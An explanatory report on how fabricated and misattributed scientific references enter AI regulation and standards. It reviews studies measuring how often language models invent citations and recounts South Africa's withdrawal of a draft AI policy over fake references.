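# Detecting fabricated and misattributed scientific evidence in AI regulation and standards

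## How scientific evidence enters AI rules and standards

Governments and standards bodies rely partly on scientific papers when they write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, campaign groups, academics and consultants cite papers to argue for or against a proposal, and officials cite them to explain a decision. A reference gives a work's authors, title, journal and date so that readers can find and check it. Some references in policy documents name the wrong authors or cite papers that do not exist. Others cite real papers that contain nothing to support the claim being made. People made these mistakes long before language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but a language model can produce a convincing reference to a nonexistent paper in seconds. Most documented cases come from documents that governments wrote or paid for, including an AI policy that South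 Africa withdrew. There is less evidence about documents that outsiders send to regulators.

### Kinds of false evidence

Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist published "Error Rates of Face Matching in Low Light" in the *Journal of Biometric Testing* in 2023, and found that three commercial systems made twice as many errors at night as by day. A campaign group wants a regulator to restrict face matching after dark, and cites research in its submission (any document an outside party gives to a regulator or standards committee to influence its decision). The group can get the citation wrong in several distinct ways.

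| Kind | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A reference to a work that does not exist | Hale and Moreau, "Night-Time Failure in Police Cameras", *Annals of Public Surveillance*, 2022. There are no such authors, article or journal. |
| Chimeric reference | A fabricated reference assembled partly from real elements that together describe no actual publication | Okafor and Lindqvist, "Street Cameras after Dark: A Five-City Audit", *Journal of Biometric Testing*, 2024. The authors and journal are real, but the two never carried out such an audit. |
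| Misattributed reference | A reference to an identifiable real work that gives the wrong authors, title, journal or identifier | "Error Rates of Face Matching in Low Light", with Hale and Moreau as its authors |
| Unsupported citation | A citation of a real work that does not back the claim it is attached to | A correct reference to the 2023 paper, after the sentence "Face matching fails more often for women at night". The paper did not compare women with men. |

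"False reference" covers fabricated references, including chimeric ones, and misattributed references. It excludes unsupported citations, since their references are accurate. A reader needs two tests to catch all of these errors. An existence check establishes whether the cited work exists as described, and a support check establishes whether the work backs the claim. The sentence about women passes the existence check but fails the support check. The misattributed reference fails the existence check, but once the reader has traced the right paper, the evidence for more errors at night is sound, and the group only has to correct the names.

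Whether a reference is chimeric or misattributed is often a matter of judgement. For example, "Okafor and Lindqvist, 'Face Matching Errors at Night', *Journal of Biometric Testing*, 2024" could be the 2023 paper with a garbled title and the wrong year, or a paper that never existed, and a checker can't tell which from the reference alone. Two careful checkers may therefore classify it differently. Where they draw the line affects counts of "fabricated" references much more than counts of all false references.

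None of these terms implies dishonesty. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucinations as plausible but inaccurate outputs that can arise without human intent to deceive. A campaigner who pastes in a hallucinated reference has been careless, but may sincerely believe the paper exists.

### Public consultations

The claim about night-time errors can reach a final text by four routes. The most visible is a public consultation on a draft rule. A US federal agency generally publishes its proposal, invites written comments and must consider them before it issues the final rule. It keeps the comments in a docket, the official file of submissions and supporting documents for one regulatory decision, which the public can usually read online. Agency staff sort the comments and answer the main points in the explanation that accompanies the rule. They must consider the points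 a comment raises, but they have no general duty to look up every paper in its footnotes. Opponents of the campaign group may look up the papers if they have the time and motive.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of what such comments contain. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related dockets at ten US agencies, then removed duplicates, supplementary attachments and anything shorter than two pages. A language model extracted about 26,500 citations from the remaining 2,664 comments, or roughly ten per comment. These totals are approximate because, in a test, about a fifth of the model's extractions did not match the researchers' own annotations. In comments of equal length, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied heavily on websites. The researchers did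 not test whether the cited works exist, so their figures indicate how many citations there are to check but not what share are false.

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may well repeat the night-time claim in their explanation of a rule but reject the restriction that the campaign group wanted, so a false reference can enter the official record without changing the law.

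### Standards committees

A standards body is an organisation, usually private, in which experts agree on technical specifications, such as how to test a product or document its risks. The best-known international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. Companies can normally choose whether to follow a standard, but legislators can attach legal consequences to that choice.

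The European Union does so with harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write in support of a particular law. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as some used in hiring or law enforcement. The presumption applies once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Public authorities then have to prove that a complying system breaks the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital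 regulation, records its listing on 14 October 2026.

Suppose a harmonised standard required tests of face matching in dim light, and the required light level came from a paper that does not exist. A company that passed the test would still get the presumption of conformity. EU member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a listed standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the listing, but only if someone notices the problem.

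The light level would start as a technical contribution from an expert on Joint Technical Committee 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee for AI. National standards bodies appoint these experts, who discuss each other's proposals and work towards consensus. International texts are refined in a similar way under ISO/IEC procedures, from a working draft to a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft. The other experts in the working group are the most likely people to open a cited paper, because they know the field and may disagree with the proposal. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its seven representatives on the committee observe without voting or drafting. The Commission cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the text follows EU procedure and matches the law. It uses a checklist for its final review,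 and the criteria it described to the Ombudsman cover matters such as coherence with legislation, clear wording and reproducible tests, but not the literature behind a requirement. About a dozen officials went through all the drafts in February 2025 and mainly reported problems with the level of detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

Outsiders can do little to make up for this. CEN-CENELEC shares working documents only with the bodies that take part in its work. The European Commission holds that experts' contributions are not part of EU law and that it must refuse requests for them in order to protect commercial interests. Any interested party may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the draft may not cite the paper that persuaded the committee. Standards separate normative references, whose content forms part of the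 requirements, from a bibliography of background material. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard sent out for enquiry in May, has a single normative reference, to another draft standard. A scientific paper would ordinarily go in the bibliography, if the drafters kept it at all, so the light level could remain in the standard with no reference to its source.

Time pressure further reduces the number of people who read a draft. CEN-CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of already active experts would finalise six of the most delayed AI drafts. Committee members also have their own AI tools, and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives practical advice on using them.

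### Consultancy reports

A ministry that lacks expertise or staff can commission a report from a consultancy. The consultancy reviews the literature, interviews people and delivers a draft. The official in charge of the contract reads the draft, sometimes with a steering group or outside reviewers. These readers want to know whether the report answers the ministry's question and whether they can defend its recommendations. The contract and the consultancy's quality control determine whether anyone must check the references. The client may assume that the fee covers this check.

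Officials who use the finding about night-time errors will probably cite the consultancy's report rather than the paper. A reader who follows their footnote will find a genuine report with the ministry's name on the cover. The false reference is in that report's own notes, so an existence check on the policy document alone would miss it.

### Drafting by officials

Officials do their own research and write the final text, wherever a claim came from. A policy adviser may take a finding from a public comment, a consultant's report or a chatbot. Colleagues, lawyers, economists and other departments then review the draft, each for their own concerns. Checking the references is usually left to the person who added them, and a reviewer who sees a complete, well-formatted list has little reason to suspect it.

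Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, documents how AI is entering rulemaking in the United States. The Department of Transportation has announced plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini model, and its general counsel has suggested that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the use of AI in rulemaking. It argues that properly checking an AI-drafted evidence file would probably take people longer than having experts compile it, but gives no timings to support this. Still, a model can draft a rule with fifty references in minutes, and a person would need far longer to open all fifty papers. US agencies must disclose the technical studies that informed a rule, so the public can look for errors that officials missed.

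### Identifiers, indexes and the gaps between them

An existence check usually begins with a Digital Object Identifier (DOI), a permanent code registered for a publication that leads to its record even if the publisher moves the web page. It starts with "10." and a number for the registrant, followed by a slash and a string that identifies the item. A working DOI proves only that some item is registered under that code. In a chimeric reference, the DOI may be real but belong to an unrelated article, so the reader has to compare the record with the reference.

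If a reference has no DOI, the reader can search a bibliographic index, which is a database of publication records. Crossref holds the details that publishers supply when they register DOIs with it, while OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar combine records from many sources and also cover works without a DOI. These indexes are strongest on journal articles and conference papers and much weaker on grey literature, which includes the reports, standards, theses, web pages and model documentation that organisations issue outside journals. Model documentation includes the "system cards" in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model, and it is the main evidence for many questions about that model. A company can revise or remove this documentation, so a reference that was correct when written may later look false.

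AI policy depends heavily on material other than the research articles that bibliographic indexes are designed to cover. Of the citations that Tran and colleagues classified, 54% led to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government resources and 6% to legal sources. About a quarter of the website citations led to news stories. Another two-thirds fell into a residual category, and the researchers did not establish how much of it consisted of company blogs, technical reports or other material. More than half of the 779 commenters cited something from their own organisation at least once, and 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When commenters cite their own organisation's documents, they may be the only ones who can readily confirm what those documents contain.

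Even the research articles are hard to trace. About 42% of them were preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, and citing preprints has quickly become more common among academics who study AI policy. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) found that 2.78% of US papers on the subject cited a preprint from the arXiv server in 2015, and 37.78% did in 2024. Preprints are easy to find, but researchers may post new versions, change the title and later publish in a journal, so an accurate reference to an early version can look misattributed when compared with the final record.

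Tran and colleagues had this problem with material they had no particular reason to distrust. OpenAlex often returned the wrong record when they searched by arXiv number, and it sometimes listed a paper as a preprint when the commenter had cited the journal version. They checked 161 references by hand and found that their matching procedure had identified the right OpenAlex record for 141. At that rate, a regulator that treated every failed match as a fabrication would wrongly label many real papers as fabricated.

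## How false references arise and how common they are

### Writing a reference from memory

A language model writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training consisted largely of predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Reference lists are common in that text and rigidly formatted, so any large model has thoroughly learned the pattern of surnames and initials, year, title, journal and page numbers. But whether it can reproduce a particular reference depends a good deal on how often that reference appeared in training.

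Suppose the campaign group from the face-matching example asks a chatbot, with web search off, for a study showing that street cameras fail at night. The model will probably begin with a surname that often appears near the topic, such as Okafor. The most likely next name is Lindqvist, because the two publish together. The real title, "Error Rates of Face Matching in Low Light", may have appeared only a few times in the training text, and many other titles would fit the authors and the topic. An invented one, "Street Cameras after Dark: A Five-City Audit", fits the group's request better. Once the model has written that title, it adds a journal and a year to match, and each addition makes the reference more coherent. The model doesn't check any of these details against a catalogue, so the group gets a correctly formatted chimeric reference to the study it hoped to find.

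Author names are the part of a reference that models most often get wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine small to medium-sized open models write about 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked each part against OpenAlex and, in doubtful cases, the web. When asked for fifteen references, the best model got the title right 40% of the time, the author names 13% and the whole reference 8%. Citation style did not affect accuracy, which was highest for the first two references in an answer and dropped sharply after that. Someone who asks for fifteen studies to back a claim can therefore expect a less accurate list than someone who asks for two.

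Chen and colleagues also found traces of these errors inside one of the models. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish correct entries from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on author names was close to useless on titles, so the model had no general signal for "invented". The researchers also located small groups of artificial neurons linked to the errors. Amplifying these neurons produced more false references, and suppressing them produced fewer. Developers may be able to build on this, but a regulator who receives a finished document has no access to the activations.

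### How often models get references wrong

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten commercial models without web search and collected 69,557 citations on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software looked up each citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the match out of 100, based mostly on the title but also on authors and year. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

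The rule is too strict for measuring invention. A second model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, and judged 71 of them to be real works. That band held 58% of the references Naser had counted as hallucinated. Treating them as real lowers the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models together from about 42% to about 17%. Most of the remaining hallucinated references are corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6% of the references that failed the strict test bore no detectable resemblance to an indexed work. The models distorted real papers far more often than they invented references from nothing, which is one reason chimeric and misattributed references are so hard to tell apart.

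The 69,557 citations also include answers in which the models only had to choose papers from a list that Naser supplied, which pulls the figures down. This may be why the overall strict rate of 42% is below the rates for both kinds of open request, which were 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55.0% when it asked for the most influential papers. Naser doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the finding that requests for recent work had the higher rate is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. All ten models showed this pattern, which makes sense because new papers have had little time to appear in training text. AI had the lowest rate of the four subjects (26.6%, against 50.1% for structural engineering), but people who argue about AI rules mostly want recent evidence, the kind of request that produced more false references.

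The prompts also required at least eight references, all to papers the model was confident existed. A model that can recall only three good references has to break one of these instructions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave noticeably fewer references than the others and had the lowest strict rates, which Naser suggests could come from training that favours caution. Newer models were not reliably better. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between generations, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. Both trends also hold under the looser matching rule. Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning, so these rates don't describe the best systems available.

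Naser concludes that models invent references only on request, but the evidence is weak because the 3,030 answers without citations came from prompts that explicitly forbade them. Naser's more useful finding is that invented references have shorter author lists and rarely include "et al." This pattern is regular enough that Naser could train a classifier on the text of references alone.

### What web search changes

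When search is on, a chatbot sends a query to a search engine, and the text of the results becomes part of the model's input. If that text contains the right title and authors, the model will most likely copy them. But it still writes the reference token by token. It can skip the search or use the wrong record, and if the results lack a detail, it can supply one from memory.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured how much error remains when models can search the web. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They then asked for each paper's full entry in BibTeX, a format for storing references so that software can typeset them. Of about 23,000 fields, such as title, year or DOI, the models got 83.6% right,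 left out 10.1%, fabricated 1.8% and copied 1.0% from some other source. The rest were partly right. Only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field.

Many of these errors would not mislead anyone about the evidence, since an entry counted as wrong even if it lacked only an issue number. Either a single detail was wrong, or the authors, title and journal were all wrong because the model had substituted an entry for a different paper. The second kind of error is much worse for readers, who may find a real paper and assume that it is the intended one.

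The models were again less accurate on recent papers. Field accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new to be in the models' training data. The models ran a search for 97% of all entries, so failure to search can't explain much of the drop. Search quality may explain much of it, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.4% on the recent papers while the other two models scored about 55%. When ordinary software fetched each paper's official record and the model revised its entry to match, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

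This experiment starts from a real paper, so it can't show how often a model with search invents a paper when a user wants support for a claim. A little evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers checked the references that five systems gave in answers about a childhood operation. All 47 from OpenEvidence, a tool that draws its answers from the medical literature, were real, whereas 13 of 39 from the general chatbot DeepSeek were fabricated. The samples are tiny, but together the two studies suggest that search makes fabrication rarer and still leaves many misattributed references, with wrong DOIs and incomplete author lists.

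### How false references get past their authors

A reference invented by a chatbot does harm only if someone leaves it in a document. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University who studies AI, described a typical case in which an author writes down something they believe to be true and asks an AI tool for a citation. An app that was polishing one of Topaz's own papers inserted a made-up reference, though he hadn't asked for a citation, and several rounds of peer review missed it before an editor noticed. Asking AI for a citation to support a claim already written is probably common among people who write submissions, since they often know what they want to say before they look for evidence.

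*GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in computer science, surveyed authors and peer reviewers about how they check references. Of 94 authors, 39 said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cited papers without reading them after an AI tool suggested them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The samples were small and made up of volunteers describing their own behaviour. The true figures may well be higher, because people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

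Someone who cites a false reference may never have used a chatbot. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) point out in *HalluCitation Matters* that people also copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, which may already contain false entries. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or shoddy manuscripts, are another source. A false reference is therefore weak evidence of how someone wrote a document, and even weaker evidence that they meant to deceive.

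### A hundred million references

When a search fails to find a cited work, the work may not exist or the index may lack it. Tran and colleagues had this difficulty with public comments. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid this problem by not judging individual references. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards in four archives. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical articles from peer-reviewed journals, and the researchers used a random tenth of it.

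Software searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for every cited title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news stories, and repaired badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A search of Google Scholar reduced it further. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and then it climbed. Because some unmatched references must be real, Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as their method's normal failure rate and count only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% did in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4%.

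By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December.

The estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary matching failures are still as common as they were before 2023. If authors have started to cite more obscure material, some of the excess references are to real works. This is unlikely to explain most of the excess, because the rise appears in all four archives, although the researchers extracted references from them in different ways. The rise is also larger in the arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds across individual papers. The method also undercounts false references because it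 checks only titles. A real title with invented authors passes as a match, so most misattributed references go uncounted. Zhao and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound for these reasons, but "conservative estimate" would be safer because nobody checked the excess references individually.

The typical affected paper is otherwise normal but has one or two references to works that do not exist. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The corresponding rises on SSRN were larger, at 7.4 and 2.0 points. Small teams and less experienced authors were more likely to produce papers with fabricated references. On SSRN, about half of the senior authors on these papers had published nothing before 2023.

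Existing controls stopped few fabricated references. An estimated 78.8% got past arXiv's moderators, although the rate of fabricated references was much higher in the manuscripts they rejected (2.2% by August 2025) than in those they accepted. The moderators can't be blamed much for this, since they don't set out to check reference lists and evidently rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Peer review did no better. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their journal versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Fabricated references can also spread after publication, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that lead to no real publication. Someone who looks up a fabricated title may therefore find what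 seems to be a record of it.

### The Lancet audit and the gap between the estimates

Topaz and colleagues published the other very large audit in May 2026 as a letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*. It covers about 2.5 million openly available PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. References in these articles often include a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a record in the main biomedical index. As CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains, software compared each reference with the record behind its identifier. Filters removed harmless mismatches, and the software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a cited work as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and otherwise as a real work with the wrong identifier.

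The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. As in the study by Zhao and colleagues, most affected papers had very few, with 2,564 of the 2,810 containing one or two. However, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30, each tailored to the topic and attributed to real urologists. Review articles, which policymakers tend to rely on, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. Topaz's team estimated that 91% of the references its method identified as fabricated really were. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

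Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years in their Lancet audit. Comparing similar dates narrows the gap, but a large difference remains. For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate was roughly 13 per 100,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is 270 per 100,000, about twenty times as high.

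The main reason is probably that the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. These made up 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references in the articles, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it was audited only if the author, a chatbot or a publisher's software had attached another work's identifier. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that the most blatant fabrications are likely to be among the excluded references. If just 1.2% of the excluded references were fabricated, that would close the gap.

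The two teams also count different things. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares their methods. Topaz and colleagues check identifiers against records and confirm individual cases, while Zhao and colleagues match titles and estimate an excess across a whole archive. Topaz and colleagues accept a reference as fabricated only after it has failed several tests, and they did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the method catches, so their number is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true rate, but it could include some real works and can't be traced to a list of confirmed cases.

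### Computer science conferences

The literature that matters most for AI rules comes largely from computer science, where several teams have checked the proceedings of major conferences for false references. Sakai and colleagues extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers in three conference series on computational linguistics, the field behind language models. They concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, because they had good databases for these. Software flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one such reference had a title with no close match. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand until they found a false one or had checked them all. They found a false reference in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged.

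The study found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last conference in the sample, the figure was 3.70%. The team stopped checking each paper at the first false reference, so the study gives only a minimum rate per reference. At EMNLP 2025, at least 154 of about 178,000 references were false, or 87 per 100,000. The true rate must be higher, since the team never checked many of the references. The study also defines false references more broadly than the two large audits do. It counts a reference as false if at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, are wrong, even if a similar paper exists.

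Definitions matter even more at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in papers that the conference accepted in 2025, but these are individual cases, not a complete count. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at the security conference USENIX Security that year had two or more likely false references. As NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers, this implies at least 500 likely false references there. Their definition includes real works cited with substantially wrong author lists, which this report counts as misattributed, and their tool only labels references as "likely" false. Even so, usually less than 1% of references at the conferences they studied were false.

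Measurement errors can invalidate an estimate entirely. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audits AI survey papers and traces all the apparent fabrication its first version had found to errors in reading the PDFs.

The table puts the main results in the same units. The rates for the Lancet audit and EMNLP follow from the published totals.

| Study | Papers covered | Papers affected | False references per 100,000 |
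|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SSRN, August 2025 | No comparable figure | 1,910 |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | No comparable figure | 390 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | No comparable figure | 270 |
| Zhao and colleagues | bioRxiv, August 2025 | No comparable figure | 210 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central open access, late 2025 | 1 in 458 (all of 2025) | About 13 |
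| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central open access, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | About 14 |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | 1 in 27 | At least 87 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 1 in 20 with two or more | Usually under 1,000 |

### What the rates imply for regulatory submissions

Nobody appears to have audited regulatory submissions on anything like this scale. Zhao and colleagues argue that false references are probably more common in government reports, legal filings and corporate documents than in science, because these documents lack comparable indexes and layers of review. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how common false references are in these documents.

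The number of fabricated citations in regulatory comments is highly uncertain. The comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, from 40 dockets, contain about 5,300 citations of research articles. Fewer than one of these would be fabricated at the rate of the Lancet audit in late 2025, about 14 at the PubMed Central rate of Zhao and colleagues, and about 100, or two or three per docket, at their SSRN rate. SSRN may be the nearest comparison, since it covers law and social science and its papers have not necessarily been peer reviewed. But most SSRN authors are academics. A trade association with a legal department may check its footnotes more carefully than they do, and a volunteer writing the night before the deadline may not check at all.

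Most citations in those comments led to other kinds of source, and we can learn almost nothing about these from the audits. Zhao and colleagues excluded non-academic references, and Topaz and colleagues checked only works with a PubMed identifier. A chatbot can invent a government report or a company's technical document as easily as a journal article. A high rate of false references could go unnoticed for longest among these sources.

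Filling the gap with rates from laboratory tests would be a mistake. Naser's figures measure the output of a model without search, before anyone has looked at it. They would apply to a submission only if its author took every reference from such a model and kept them all. The rates for published papers are much lower because authors find many references themselves and discard some of the false ones. These published-paper rates may also be out of date, since the data of Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025 and those of Topaz and colleagues in February 2026, and both show the rate still rising.

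The pattern of a few false references spread across many documents probably applies to regulatory submissions better than any particular percentage does, because people write most of a document themselves and ask these tools for a reference here and there. A regulator should therefore expect false references mainly in submissions that look respectable. Looking up a handful of references will usually miss them. If one reference in a list of forty is false, a check of five chosen at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Even looking up all forty would not detect unsupported citations, which none of these audits counted.

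## Official documents and submissions found to contain false references

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. The dates come from *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government news agency. The draft was meant to make the country a leader in AI on the continent. It proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority and tax breaks for companies, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

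On 24 April, Article One, a civil rights group, wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft AI policy. The next day, News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters had checked the policy's 67 references and concluded that at least six were made up. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, attributes the same count to Article One's letter, so it is unclear who counted first.

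News24 printed five of the references. One cited an article in the *AI Policy Journal*, but the reporters found no evidence that this journal exists. The other four named real journals, which makes them chimeric references. The reporters asked the editors of three of these journals, and all said they had no record of the article or had never published it. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* added that the journal had never published anyone with the first author's surname. The reporters checked the cited volume and issue of the fourth journal, the *Journal of African Law*, and did not find the article. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, independently checked three references and reached the same conclusion. Fourie then ran the three through an AI tool, which gave the same result, though that adds little to a search by hand.

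An editor's denial is about the best evidence that an article does not exist, because it doesn't depend on an index's coverage. Getting one takes time, which may be why News24 could not say how many of the remaining references were false. Six of 67 is 9%, but some entries were submissions the government had received or other documents that were not presented as journal articles, so the share of false references among the academic ones must have been higher. Later accounts have obscured this distinction. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article by Rachel George from the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes all 67 as academic citations.

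The department at first told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" which did not affect the policy's substance. But on 26 April, a day after the story and 16 days after publication, Malatsi withdrew the draft. He said the failure had compromised its integrity and credibility, and called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation". ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the notice formally withdrawing the policy appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June and took effect that day. The original deadline for comments had passed by then.

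### The inquiry and the redraft

Malatsi and senior officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The department stressed that the suspensions were a precaution and that using AI was not in itself misconduct. It objected that nobody had disclosed the use or verified the sources.

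The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, gave the committee another explanation, saying the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish as background material. When the chair asked whether fictitious references in South African policy had really come from Chile, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and pointed to the continuing investigation.

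This explanation is hard to reconcile with the references. Four of the five that News24 printed have "South Africa" in the title, and the fifth has "Africa". It would be strange for a Chilean document to cite "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" or "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa". A chatbot could have replaced Chilean references with ones that sounded South African while someone was translating or editing, which would make both accounts partly true. But this is a guess. Officials have admitted that they used ChatGPT, but they have not publicly established what produced the six references, or how.

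Malatsi accepted some of the blame. ITWeb reported that the minister admitted the ministry "did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and that the department had no system to catch undeclared AI material. Several members of the committee suspected that the two officials were scapegoats, since many people had handled the draft before it reached the Gazette. Their suspicion had some basis, because the department began work on the policy in 2024 and took it through many versions, and everyone who approved it could have looked up a reference.

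The minister has since appointed a panel of seven outside experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel is unpaid and advisory, and the department remains responsible for the drafting. The panel's tasks include assessing the evidence and references behind the policy, so those in the new draft should be checked this time.

That draft has been delayed repeatedly. In May the department planned to take it to cabinet in November and December and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September the minister was promising only to take it to cabinet by the end of March, Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Public comment will follow, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In late November officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it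 on the redraft, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

The public will have waited about a year for a second chance to comment on a policy that failed because of its reference list. News24's check of the list could not show whether any of the policy's proposals relied on the made-up articles, but Fourie told News24 that the fake references cast doubt on the whole document.

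### The Home Affairs white paper

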